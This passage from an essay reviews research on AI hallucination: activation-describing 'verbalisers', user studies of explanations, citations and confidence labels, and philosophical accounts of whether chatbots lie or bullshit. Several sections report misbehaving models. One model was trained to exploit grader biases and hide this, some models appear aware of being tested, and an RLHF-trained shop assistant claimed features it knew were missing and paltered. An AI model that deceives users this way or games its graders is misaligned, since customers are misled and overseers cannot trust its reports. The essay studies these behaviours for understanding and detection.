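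Researchers can also use the descriptions to intervene on the target model. They edit a description, run both versions through the reconstructor, and add the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. In one example, the verbaliser described a coming rhyme on "rabbit" at the end of a line about a man who grabs a carrot. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description. At high enough strengths, this edit stopped the model from ending the couplet with "rabbit", and it often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The researchers count only about half of their attempts as successful, and some of the verses were odd.

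That edit contained the word "mouse", so it may just have promoted the word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. The edit named no number, so the description apparently captured something that affected the choice. However, the effect is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

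Anthropic also tried the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that it had trained to exploit the supposed biases of the system that graded it, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with access to the descriptions found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held information about the motive. It might have supplied some of that information itself instead of reading it from the activation.

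### Accurate reconstruction, false sentences

The verbaliser is also a language model, and it too produces fluent but false text. For the carrot poem, it referred to a line about "wearing my white jacket" that was not in the prompt. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each against the text the target model had read. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the general theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% about specific details.

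Most of the false claims were near misses. For a text about Korean court records, a description might name a king who belonged to the right dynasty but did not appear in the text. Reconstruction can succeed even when a sentence is false. If the verbaliser writes "the text mentions King Jungjong" for every passage about the Joseon dynasty, the reconstructor learns to associate that phrase with Joseon history and rebuilds the activation well. The score measures whether the pair passes on the right information, which it can do with a false sentence as long as the reconstructor interprets that sentence consistently.

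The objective does not require readable text. In early runs without the initial training on Claude's guesses, some verbalisers began producing gibberish while the FVE kept rising. Readability comes mainly from that initial training, along with a penalty for straying too far from it. The guesses may also have introduced biases, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they did not study carefully.

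Paraphrasing a finished description, shuffling its snippets or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code. These tests don't establish whether a description is true, because a false claim such as "The text mentions King Jungjong" remains false when it is reworded or translated.

With further training, reconstruction improved, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same and the writing got worse. The descriptions did become more informative on five tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, though one of these scores rose only from 83% to 86%. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one did, but only on average, so reconstruction is a poor test of whether any single sentence is true.

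Repetition is a better guide in practice, because claims that also appear in the descriptions of nearby tokens are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and distrust isolated details. They then seek confirmation from other methods, as they did with the rigged tool.

These error rates cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model "believes" or "suspects" are more interesting, but they can't be checked against the text. One way to test them is to change the conditions and see whether the descriptions change in the expected direction. Anthropic did this for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Such signs appeared on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations whose users had opted in to training. This is good evidence that the descriptions track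 something related to testing, but it doesn't show that the model suspected a test in any particular conversation.

A verbaliser could describe the activation at the last token of the birthday prompt, just before the model produced "03". If the description was "obscure academic, date expected, answer uncertain", and the descriptions of nearby tokens repeated the uncertainty, that would be some evidence that the model was guessing. A researcher could then change "obscure" to "famous" in the description, add the resulting difference to the activations and see whether the model abstained less often. Generating up to 500 tokens of description for each activation is practical for one prompt, but not for every answer a public chatbot gives.

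If the verbaliser instead wrote "recalls 3 July from a faculty page", the description would be specific, satisfying and probably invented.

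## Do explanations help people notice false text?

An explanation helps readers notice false text only if it makes them better at telling true answers from false ones. Experiments therefore have to measure both how often people accept correct answers and how often they accept false ones. An explanation that makes every answer more convincing raises both rates. Most explanations in these experiments are arguments that the answer is correct, the kind chatbots add by default. These arguments can be plausible without being faithful to what the model did.

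### Arguments for right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some responses contained only an answer. Others added a paragraph of supporting detail, three links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

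| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more than right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding only sources cut agreement with wrong answers by ten points, but adding an explanation as well removed most of that benefit.

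An earlier experiment found greater harm. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, and gave some of them explanations written by that year's ChatGPT. On average, people who read the explanations judged 74% of claims correctly, compared with 59% for people with no help. Another group read ten Wikipedia passages and did about as well (73%), but took two and a half times as long. When ChatGPT was wrong, however, accuracy was only 35% with its explanation, compared with 49% with no help and 54% with the passages. Showing the passages along with the explanation raised accuracy only to 43%.

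Both experiments used systems that were wrong more often than current models would be on such questions, and this affects which kind of help is best. If the percentages in the table held for a version of Theta that was right on more than about 57% of questions, people would reach more correct answers with explanations and sources than with sources alone. Adding the explanations would still lead people to accept more of Theta's false answers.

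### Why the explanation of a wrong answer looks right

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, gave 136 people short passages, questions about them and answers that supposedly came from an AI system. Most people also saw an explanation, either a heat map of the passage or a few sentences of text. Across all groups, participants accepted 515 of 544 right answers and 261 of 544 wrong ones. No type of explanation made a significant difference to accuracy, and people who saw no explanation did about as well as those who saw the best type. With only about 15 people per group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. People who trusted the system more tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.38), though distrust was bound to help when half of the answers were wrong.

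One question was what title Genghis Khan received posthumously. According to the passage, his son gave him the title Khagan after his death, and he was "also to be posthumously declared the founder of the Yuan dynasty". BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the heat map highlighted "posthumously declared". The word "posthumously" links the question to the wrong phrase, which probably explains both the answer and the highlighting. The heat map may well be faithful, but it makes the mistake look well supported. In the library summary, highlighting the article's word "costly" could likewise make the invented £240,000 look sourced.

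*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* argues that this risk arises because such models operate on associations, so the associations that lead to a wrong answer will also supply an explanation that seems to fit it.

That can't be the only reason. In the 2024 experiment, a different model, ChatGPT, wrote explanations for BERT's answers. Other explanations came from people who had misread the passage. Kim and colleagues got theirs by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. A model told to defend an answer can apparently do so convincingly wherever the answer came from.

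### Arguments on both sides

One-sided arguments can mislead people, so Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim. People's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on those it had got right, because people now had to choose between two arguments from the same system. One false claim put the baseball manager Joe Torre third on the all-time list of wins. ChatGPT repeated that he was third when asked to support the claim and correctly put him fifth when asked to refute it, so a reader who didn't know the record could only pick the argument that sounded better.

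Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report a newer experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates to judge whether the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had correctly answered problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

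| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

Two-sided arguments again led people to accept the fewest wrong answers. But each group had only 25 people, so each figure in the last column is based on about 100 judgements, and chance could explain differences of this size.

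In a study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers equally often with the full reasoning trace and with no explanation. They accepted more right answers with the full trace, so on balance it helped. The paper concludes that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but its figures don't support this for wrong answers.

More worryingly, people said in 83% of cases that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for DeepSeek-R1's actual reasoning. A different model wrote the one-sided argument afterwards, so it couldn't have been a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached the answer.

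In one recent study, by contrast, explanations clearly helped people catch an AI's mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested explanations on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, which asks people to analyse short arguments. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its mistakes and agreed with 62.5% of its right answers. Those who also saw an explanation by a language model corrected 47.5% of the mistakes and agreed with 89.2% of the right answers.

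The type of question may account for the difference. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text and may notice a bad one. Readers can't check the population of Brazil or Adam Kalai's birthday by reasoning alone, so no argument for "03-07" as his birthday, however clear, would help them see that the date is wrong. Explanations don't always help even when readers can check the answer. The 2024 passages were short enough for people to read themselves, and the explanations added little.

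### Sources and contradictions

Sources did best against false answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful. The links were also unusually good. The researchers found that all were real and relevant, and that they tended to be accurate.

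*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that when chatbots were instructed to cite sources, their citation rates did not correspond to their accuracy. Some participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so bad links could increase trust in false answers.

Better design can make sources easier to use. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes citations that unfold inside the answer to show the relevant excerpt, then the evidence that the excerpt cites. In a lab study, people who used them made better corrections to AI-written claims, with about as much effort as people who used a chatbot for reading papers. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that link a chatbot's claims about data to the steps of the analysis behind them. Participants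 judged correct claims to be more accurate with these citations than with no explanation, and incorrect claims to be less accurate with them than with the program code. In the library summary, a similar citation would link "£240,000" to the sentence about the roof, where a reader would find no figure.

Contradictions also help people notice errors. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half, not two-thirds. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the questions they belonged to may have been easier to get right for other reasons. However, in the earlier fact-checking experiment, Si and colleagues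 also found that people who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself.

Readers have this cue only when the model makes a visible slip, and a more fluent model may make fewer. They can also look for contradictions by asking the same question in a new conversation. Anyone who saw all three of DeepSeek-V3's dates for Adam Kalai's birthday would know that at least two were wrong. This check misses a false answer that the model repeats every time.

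### Confidence labels and hedges

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A reader who relied on hedges to spot errors would therefore miss about three-quarters of them. Hedging was barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56.

Developers could instead display a confidence rating beside each answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The wrong gardening answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and the wrong medical answer gave five times the usual starting dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most participants also saw a confidence rating, such as "high confidence" or "30%", which the researchers assigned regardless of whether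 the answer was correct.

On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, people gave answers marked as high-confidence an average of 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. Their ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by the same small amount, so a confidence rating affected their judgements about as much as the truth of the answer did, and it would mislead them whenever it was wrong. The experiment measured opinions of a single screenshot, not what people would do with the advice. In interviews, Warren and colleagues also found that people disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer.

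Accurate confidence ratings have drawbacks too. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw the AI's probability for its answer corrected more of its mistakes (35.0%, up from 27.5%), but their agreement with its right answers fell from 62.5% to 55.0%. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier work in which software marked uncertain words. People relied less on false answers, but they often took longer and did not reliably get better at deciding when to trust the system.

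Marking individual words can at least show people where to look. Some participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) used such marks as an "attention guide" for deciding what to verify. Others ignored them, either because they didn't know where the numbers came from or because they had noticed that the stated certainty didn't match the quality of the answers.

### Changing something and seeing the effect

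In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (June 2026), Pafla, Larson, Hoey and Hancock draw a more radical conclusion from experiments like these. They argue that people come to understand a system by using it, as they understand a hammer by hammering, and that explainability isn't a property inside a model that researchers can extract and show to users. In their view, a system is explainable to people only if they can change something and see a dependable effect.

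Their main example is an imaginary clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. It uses a simple score:

score = 1.0 × (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 × (raised troponin) + 0.5 × (age over 65) − 1.0 × (clear non-cardiac cause)

Each item in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if not, and a patient who scores at least 2 goes on the fast track. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Suppose a nurse enters the details of a patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG and no troponin result yet. The score is 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the patient waits. When the troponin result comes back high, the nurse changes one entry and the score becomes 2.5. If a doctor asks why the patient is now on the fast track, the nurse can point to the ECG and the troponin, and anyone can check the sum.

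The clinic later adds a chatbot, which recommends the fast track and gives sensible-sounding reasons. The doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed to normal, and the chatbot replies that this "depends on the overall picture". When the nurse updates the troponin result, the recommendation and the reasons change in a way the staff could not have predicted.

A clear rule can still be a bad one, but it makes some mistakes easier to see. In this case, the scoring rule treats a missing troponin result as normal, and the staff can see that this alone keeps the patient's score below 2. A chatbot could make the same mistake in the middle of a fluent paragraph, where it may be harder to notice.

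The example is a thought experiment. A current model might well give the doctor a precise answer, but the authors argue that nothing guarantees the model's next recommendation will match that answer. They don't claim that language models can never be explainable. A chatbot connected to a record or simulation that users can edit might meet their standard.

The standard is too strict if the aim is only to help people notice false text. A link to a source doesn't let readers change anything about the model, but sources reduced agreement with false answers. Predictable effects matter more to people who must make the same kind of decision repeatedly and justify each one, like the clinic's staff.

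### Do researchers find their own concepts inside models?

In the same paper, Pafla, Larson, Hoey and Hancock object to the study of models' internals. To make a huge network understandable, researchers divide its activity into pieces, group the pieces and name the groups. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith warned of "inscription errors", in which people build their own assumptions into a system and then read them back as discoveries. Pafla and colleagues think the labels on Anthropic's attribution graphs carry this danger, because a reader may take a label such as "Texas" for the model's own concept when people supplied it.

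The best reply is that a concept supplied by researchers can still fail a test. The critics are right that intervening on a model is part of the human work of interpretation, but researchers don't control the result. Swapping the "Texas" features for "California" ones changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. If the label had existed only in the researchers' minds, there would have been no reason to expect that answer. Other labels have done worse. Removing the components that Nguyen and colleagues called "commitment-promoting" made models answer more often, not less.

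The criticism still has some merit, because passing a test doesn't show that a label is right. The "Texas" features might represent the state, or just whatever makes "Austin" a likely next word. In either case, swapping the features would remove "Austin" from the answer. A researcher could test which description is right by asking the model for something else about the state, such as its largest city, and checking whether the same swap changes that answer too. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence doesn't fully support the label "Texas".

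The paper also argues that studies of a model's internals give ordinary users nothing they can act on. This is a fair objection to showing an attribution graph to someone who wonders why a model gave a wrong birthday, but it doesn't apply to developers, who can change the model and test the result. The paper accepts that such methods are useful for auditing and debugging. Users can also benefit from explanations they never see. For example, text matching led OLMo's developers to remove statements about cutoff dates from their training data.

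## Do language models have intentions behind what they say?

Suppose three people each tell a friend, falsely, that Adam Kalai was born on 3 July. The first knows that the real date is in autumn and wants the friend to get it wrong, so this person is lying. The second read the date off the wrong line of a list and has made an error. The third has no idea, but gave a date because the friend asked and any date seemed better than none. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses "bullshitting" as a technical term for what the third person is doing.

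Each name presupposes something about the speaker. A liar believes the statement is false and intends the listener to accept it. Someone who makes an error was trying to say something true and failed. Someone who bullshits doesn't care whether the statement is true. Someone who hallucinates seems to perceive something that isn't there, though a chatbot asked for a birthday perceives nothing. Anyone who applies one of these words to DeepSeek-V3's "03-07" has therefore begun to explain it. Someone who calls it a lie has reason to look for a motive, while someone who calls it an error has reason to look for a bad source.

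### The argument that ChatGPT bullshits

Frankfurt set out the idea in a 1986 essay, *On Bullshit*. Fisher (2024) gives a standard summary of it in four conditions:

1. The bullshitter is indifferent to whether the statement is true.
2. The bullshitter is indifferent to what the audience believes.
3. The bullshitter intends to deceive the audience into thinking that this is not bullshit.
4. Bullshitting and lying are incompatible.

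Fisher's example is a politician who tells a town that its people make it the wonderful place it is. The politician neither knows nor cares whether this is true, or whether anyone believes it, as long as the speech seems sincere.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that chatbots produce bullshit, which they define as speech produced with indifference to its truth. It is "hard" bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, and "soft" if not. They argue that ChatGPT either has no intentions or has intentions that reflect its design, which is to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it. In both cases it does not intend to convey truths, so they conclude that its output is at least soft bullshit. This includes its correct answers, because the same process produces them.

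"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues more tentatively that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. It compares training to artificial selection, as in animal breeding, and notes that some philosophers credit the products of selection with goals. If ChatGPT's function counts as a goal, the goal is to pass for someone with beliefs, which would mislead people about what ChatGPT is doing.

The claim about design is the weak step. It fits a base model, which is trained only to continue text, but post-training can reward correct answers. Some current models abstain on nearly everything they don't know, and Gemini 4 Argon's "hallucination rate" of 4% would be surprising if its training had ignored truth. Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing doesn't involve indifference to truth either. A student who guesses in an exam wants to be right but has no incentive to leave the answer blank. If "03-07" is a guess of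 this kind, the model's fault was presenting it without marking it as a guess.

### Judging the output instead of the process

In *Output first*, Wyatt reports a reply by Gunkel and Coghlan (2025), who agree that language models sometimes produce bullshit but would define it by flaws in the output, such as falsity, exaggeration or shallowness. One of their reasons is that models developers have tuned for correctness seem to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Another is that comparing models with human bullshitters makes them look too much like people, because a human bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't, while it is highly contentious whether a model could care at all. They also object that Hicks, Humphries and Slater's account condemns everything a model writes.

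Wyatt illustrates the last objection with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exist. In the other, Claude reviews a philosopher's draft and finds real flaws that the author had missed. Most people would call the list bullshit but not the review. Wyatt's own definition gives the same result, since it classes as bullshit any assertion that is offered as a contribution to some inquiry but doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims.

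This is a reasonable way to sort good answers from bad ones, but it does little to explain them. If a model repeats the misprinted article's claim that the Mill Lane library will close in May, it has done what the user asked. Its answer is still bullshit on Wyatt's definition, because it doesn't help anyone find out when the library closes. A blind guess at a birthday that happened to be right would not be bullshit. The definition thus groups a faithful report with an invention, and separates a right guess from a wrong one even though both came from the same process. Wyatt accepts that questions about the process remain, but treats them as a separate matter. He also grants that Gunkel and Coghlan's reasons aren't decisive, because a more sophisticated account of the process might answer some of them.

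### Can something without a mind be indifferent?

Fisher keeps the focus on the process but doubts that Frankfurt's conditions apply to a machine. If indifference is a state of mind, a system without a mind can't have it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater read indifference as the absence of any concern for truth. On that reading, anything that lacks attitudes is indifferent.

Fisher replies that the same problem arises for bullshitting, because a bullshitter also has to say something. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach may happen to spell "hi", but neither is bullshitting, because neither is a speaker. On the usual view, speakers need intentions, so if language models have none, they don't say anything and can't be indifferent to what they say.

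Fisher solves this by replacing the attitude with a procedure. He defines "mindless bullshitting" as issuing propositional content in response to a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing whether that content is true or false. A model that only generates likely text meets this definition, but one that checks its text against outside sources before releasing it does not, even if the sources are poor and the result is false. The same goes for software that fetches a statement and passes it on unchanged.

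This is the most useful definition in the debate because we can test whether it applies. Behaviour alone may not be enough to tell, though, as Fisher's own example shows. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. ChatGPT placed the event in the summer of 1992 and described Major emerging soaked but smiling. When asked again in November, it replied that there was no record of such an incident. ChatGPT seemed to Fisher to have begun checking its answers, but other users were still getting invented accounts. The second reply could have come from a check, from further training or from a different random draw.

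The definition is also harder to apply to what researchers have since found inside models. The features that respond to unfamiliar names can make a model decline to answer, but they don't assess whether a statement is true. They would respond the same way to "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July" and to the same sentence with the true date. A model that abstains because of them is therefore doing more than generating likely text, but it isn't checking a fact. Supplying a document doesn't guarantee a check either, since the model that added £240,000 to the library summary had the article in its prompt.

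### A bullshit index

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to measure indifference to truth. They treat AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, with "effective" beliefs and intentions.

Their main experiment uses a simulated shop. A customer can see only the prices of three products and asks an assistant for one with a certain feature, such as support for 5G. The researchers tell the assistant that the cheapest product has the feature, that it lacks it, or neither. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after training it for immediate customer satisfaction with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a kind of post-training that makes highly rated answers more probable. They used another language model to judge what the assistant had claimed.

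| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training met its goal, since more than 80% of answers then got the top rating. It also taught the assistant to promise features even when it had just read that they were missing.

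To measure how far such claims depart from what a model "believes", Liang and colleagues define a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. For each statement, the belief p is the probability the model gives to "true", and the claim is either "true" or "false". μ₁ is the average belief for statements it claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of "true" claims.

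Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, then μ₁ = 0.85, μ₀ = 0.15, σ = 0.35 and q = 0.5, which gives r = 0.99 and an index of 0.01. If it reversed every claim, r would be −0.99 and the index would still be 0.01. Liang and colleagues interpret a strong negative correlation as lying. If the model claimed that only the first and last statements were true, the average belief would be 0.5 in both groups and the index would be 1, the score for complete indifference.

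Training raised the index by 0.285. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the products changed much less than its claims to customers. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

### Does the index measure indifference?

The index depends partly on how often a model answers yes. If a model with the same four beliefs claims a statement is true whenever its belief exceeds 0.15, it claims the first three are true. Its beliefs completely determine its claims, so it is not indifferent to them, but its index is 0.35 because it answers yes too readily. The trained assistants answered yes far more often than before, which may account for some of the rise.

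A more serious problem is that the index would classify most liars as bullshitters. Liars who reverse every statement are rare and easy to catch. Ordinary liars lie only when it suits them. For example, a salesperson might be asked about 100 features, and be 90% sure that the product has each of 50 of them but only 10% sure about each of the other 50. The salesperson says yes to 99 and admits that one of the doubtful ones is missing. The index is about 0.90, close to the value for complete indifference to the truth. Yet the salesperson may know exactly which answers are false and give them to make the sale.

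The table is also evidence against complete indifference to the truth. After training, the assistant claimed the feature 97.8% of the time when the product had it and 67.9% of the time when it didn't. What the assistant knew about the product still changed the rate by 30 percentage points, down from 76 before training.

Liang and colleagues call p the model's "internal belief", but they measure it by asking a multiple-choice question and reading the probability of the first token of the answer. This makes p a second output, from a different prompt. The experiment therefore shows that the model answers a multiple-choice question differently from a customer, which is useful to know. Treating the multiple-choice answer as the belief and the sales pitch as a departure from it is an extra assumption, though a natural one, because the multiple-choice prompt does less to encourage an answer that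 pleases the user.

The same study counts several kinds of bullshit, including "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns and omits its high risks. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shop after training, and it became the most harmful kind, judged by how much worse off it left customers. But the definition of paltering includes an intention to mislead, and the language model that did the labelling was given only text. People who labelled some of the same material barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though the automatic labels matched the majority view 70% to 90% of the time.

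These results come from small models that the researchers trained specifically to satisfy customers who couldn't check the answers. They show what that kind of reward can do, but provide little evidence about how often today's commercial assistants behave this way.

### Ascribing beliefs because they predict behaviour

Liang and colleagues' "effective" beliefs resemble an older idea. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the practice of predicting what a system will do by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a theory built on this idea, called interpretationism. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge such explanations by three criteria:

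- accuracy, meaning that the predictions are mostly right
- power, meaning that it makes predictions in many different circumstances
- tractability, meaning that the predictions are easy to derive

"The apple fell because it wanted to" is easy to apply but has no predictive power, because we can't tell in advance when an apple will want to fall. "She bought a coffee because she wanted one" lets us predict that she won't want another after several cups and may want one again tomorrow. An explanation from atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict what she'll order.

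Lederman and Mahowald think an interpretationist could reasonably ascribe beliefs to language models. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will write that Lu reads French, teaches students and holds office hours. It is much easier to predict all of this from the belief that Lu is a professor than from the model's weights. A belief can also explain false output. If a model invents the detail that Lu teaches at Harvard and then writes that Lu has an office in Cambridge, a false belief is a good explanation. The explanation would fail if the model's answers about Lu constantly contradicted one another.

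That gives a practical way to tell some kinds of false output apart. If we ascribe to DeepSeek-V3 the belief that Kalai was born on 3 July, we should expect it to give that date again, but it also gave 15 June and 1 January. So on this theory it has no belief about his birthday, and its answers were neither lies nor honest mistakes. OLMo 2's statement that its knowledge ended in August 2023 may be different. If the model gives that date however people ask, and describes events from early 2023 as things it should know about, then it has a false belief in the interpretationist's sense, and its statement is an error.

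Hicks, Humphries and Slater also appeal to the intentional stance, but they use it to support the claim that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. They argue that anyone who assumes ChatGPT wants to convey truth will predict its behaviour badly. Whether they are right must depend on the model. Someone who assumed that Gemini 4 Argon aims at the truth would correctly expect it to decline most of the questions it can't answer, but the same assumption would lead to worse predictions about a model that guesses on more than half of them.

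Many philosophers reject interpretationism because they think beliefs depend on what happens inside a system, regardless of its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald present it as one theory among several. Under interpretationism, a system needs neither consciousness nor much intelligence to have beliefs, and on many theories fish have beliefs too.

### Libraries, photocopiers and new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, technologies that pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald develop this into a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that any meaning in their output derives from the meaning of human text.

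A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even though the photocopier has no intentions, because an unbroken causal chain connects the copy to an author who meant to refer to him. This account needs a further step to cover language models, which mostly write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its data, producing "Plato was born in 1564". The sentence is new and false, but it means something because its words and structure both come from meaningful text. They argue that language models do this on a larger scale, producing intelligible text because they were trained on it, and that models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

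A false statement can arise without anyone intending it. For example, "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July" combines a real name, a common sentence pattern and other people's date of birth.

Names that the model makes up are harder to explain as inheriting their reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had called him that, so it can't have inherited the reference from the training text.

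They consider whether some person's intentions could supply the reference instead:

- The people who rated the model's answers could supply it, but models without such training can plausibly do the same task.
- The developers could supply it, but two teams might build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's version could refer.
- The user who wrote the prompt could supply it, but the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random process had generated the prompt.
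- The reader could supply it, which they think is the most promising option. But imagine a frog that evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain. Listeners could learn about the weather from it, yet the frog's croak isn't an English word.

If the model has intentions, it can name someone the way people do, which solves the puzzle. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, as interpretationists understand them. The evidence is fairly weak because it rests on an intuition about a random prompt that hardly anyone has had reason to form. A defender of the library view can also deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anybody until a reader works out who fits the description. Even if the argument succeeds, intending to use a name for Robespierre is very different from intending to deceive.

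### If the output means nothing, can it be false?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) draw the opposite conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions, and that language models lack suitable intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Suppose Sita sees something in the window, takes it for the animal and says this, while everyone else can see that it's sports equipment. Most people would judge that what Sita said is false, even though her listeners would naturally take her to mean the equipment. Her intention fixes the meaning, so if a model produced the same sentence with no intention behind it, nothing would settle which kind of bat the sentence was about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because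 any string of marks could have meant something else in another language. In their view, readers only pretend that the output has a meaning, and this "ersatz meaning" is often useful.

If a model's output means nothing, it can't be false. "03-07" would be just marks that a reader takes for a date, not a lie, an error or bullshit. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept something like this, and describe hallucinations as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation.

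Their case that models lack the right intentions relies partly on how models encode text. The characters "bat" get the same number and the same list of values whether the text is about the animal or the cricket bat, so they conclude that the model can't tell the two apart. But the values are the same only when the text enters the network. In later layers, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, so the activations at "bat" will differ between a text about caves and one about cricket.

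Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that activations, too, are open to many interpretations. But their own account of human speakers requires internal states that correspond to things in the world and explain what the speaker goes on to say, not explicit thoughts about meaning. The "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are at least candidates for such states, since swapping them for others changed the model's answer. Whether they represent Texas itself is still open, but experiments can provide evidence, and the way a model splits text into tokens can't rule it out.

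### How a name can refer without an intention

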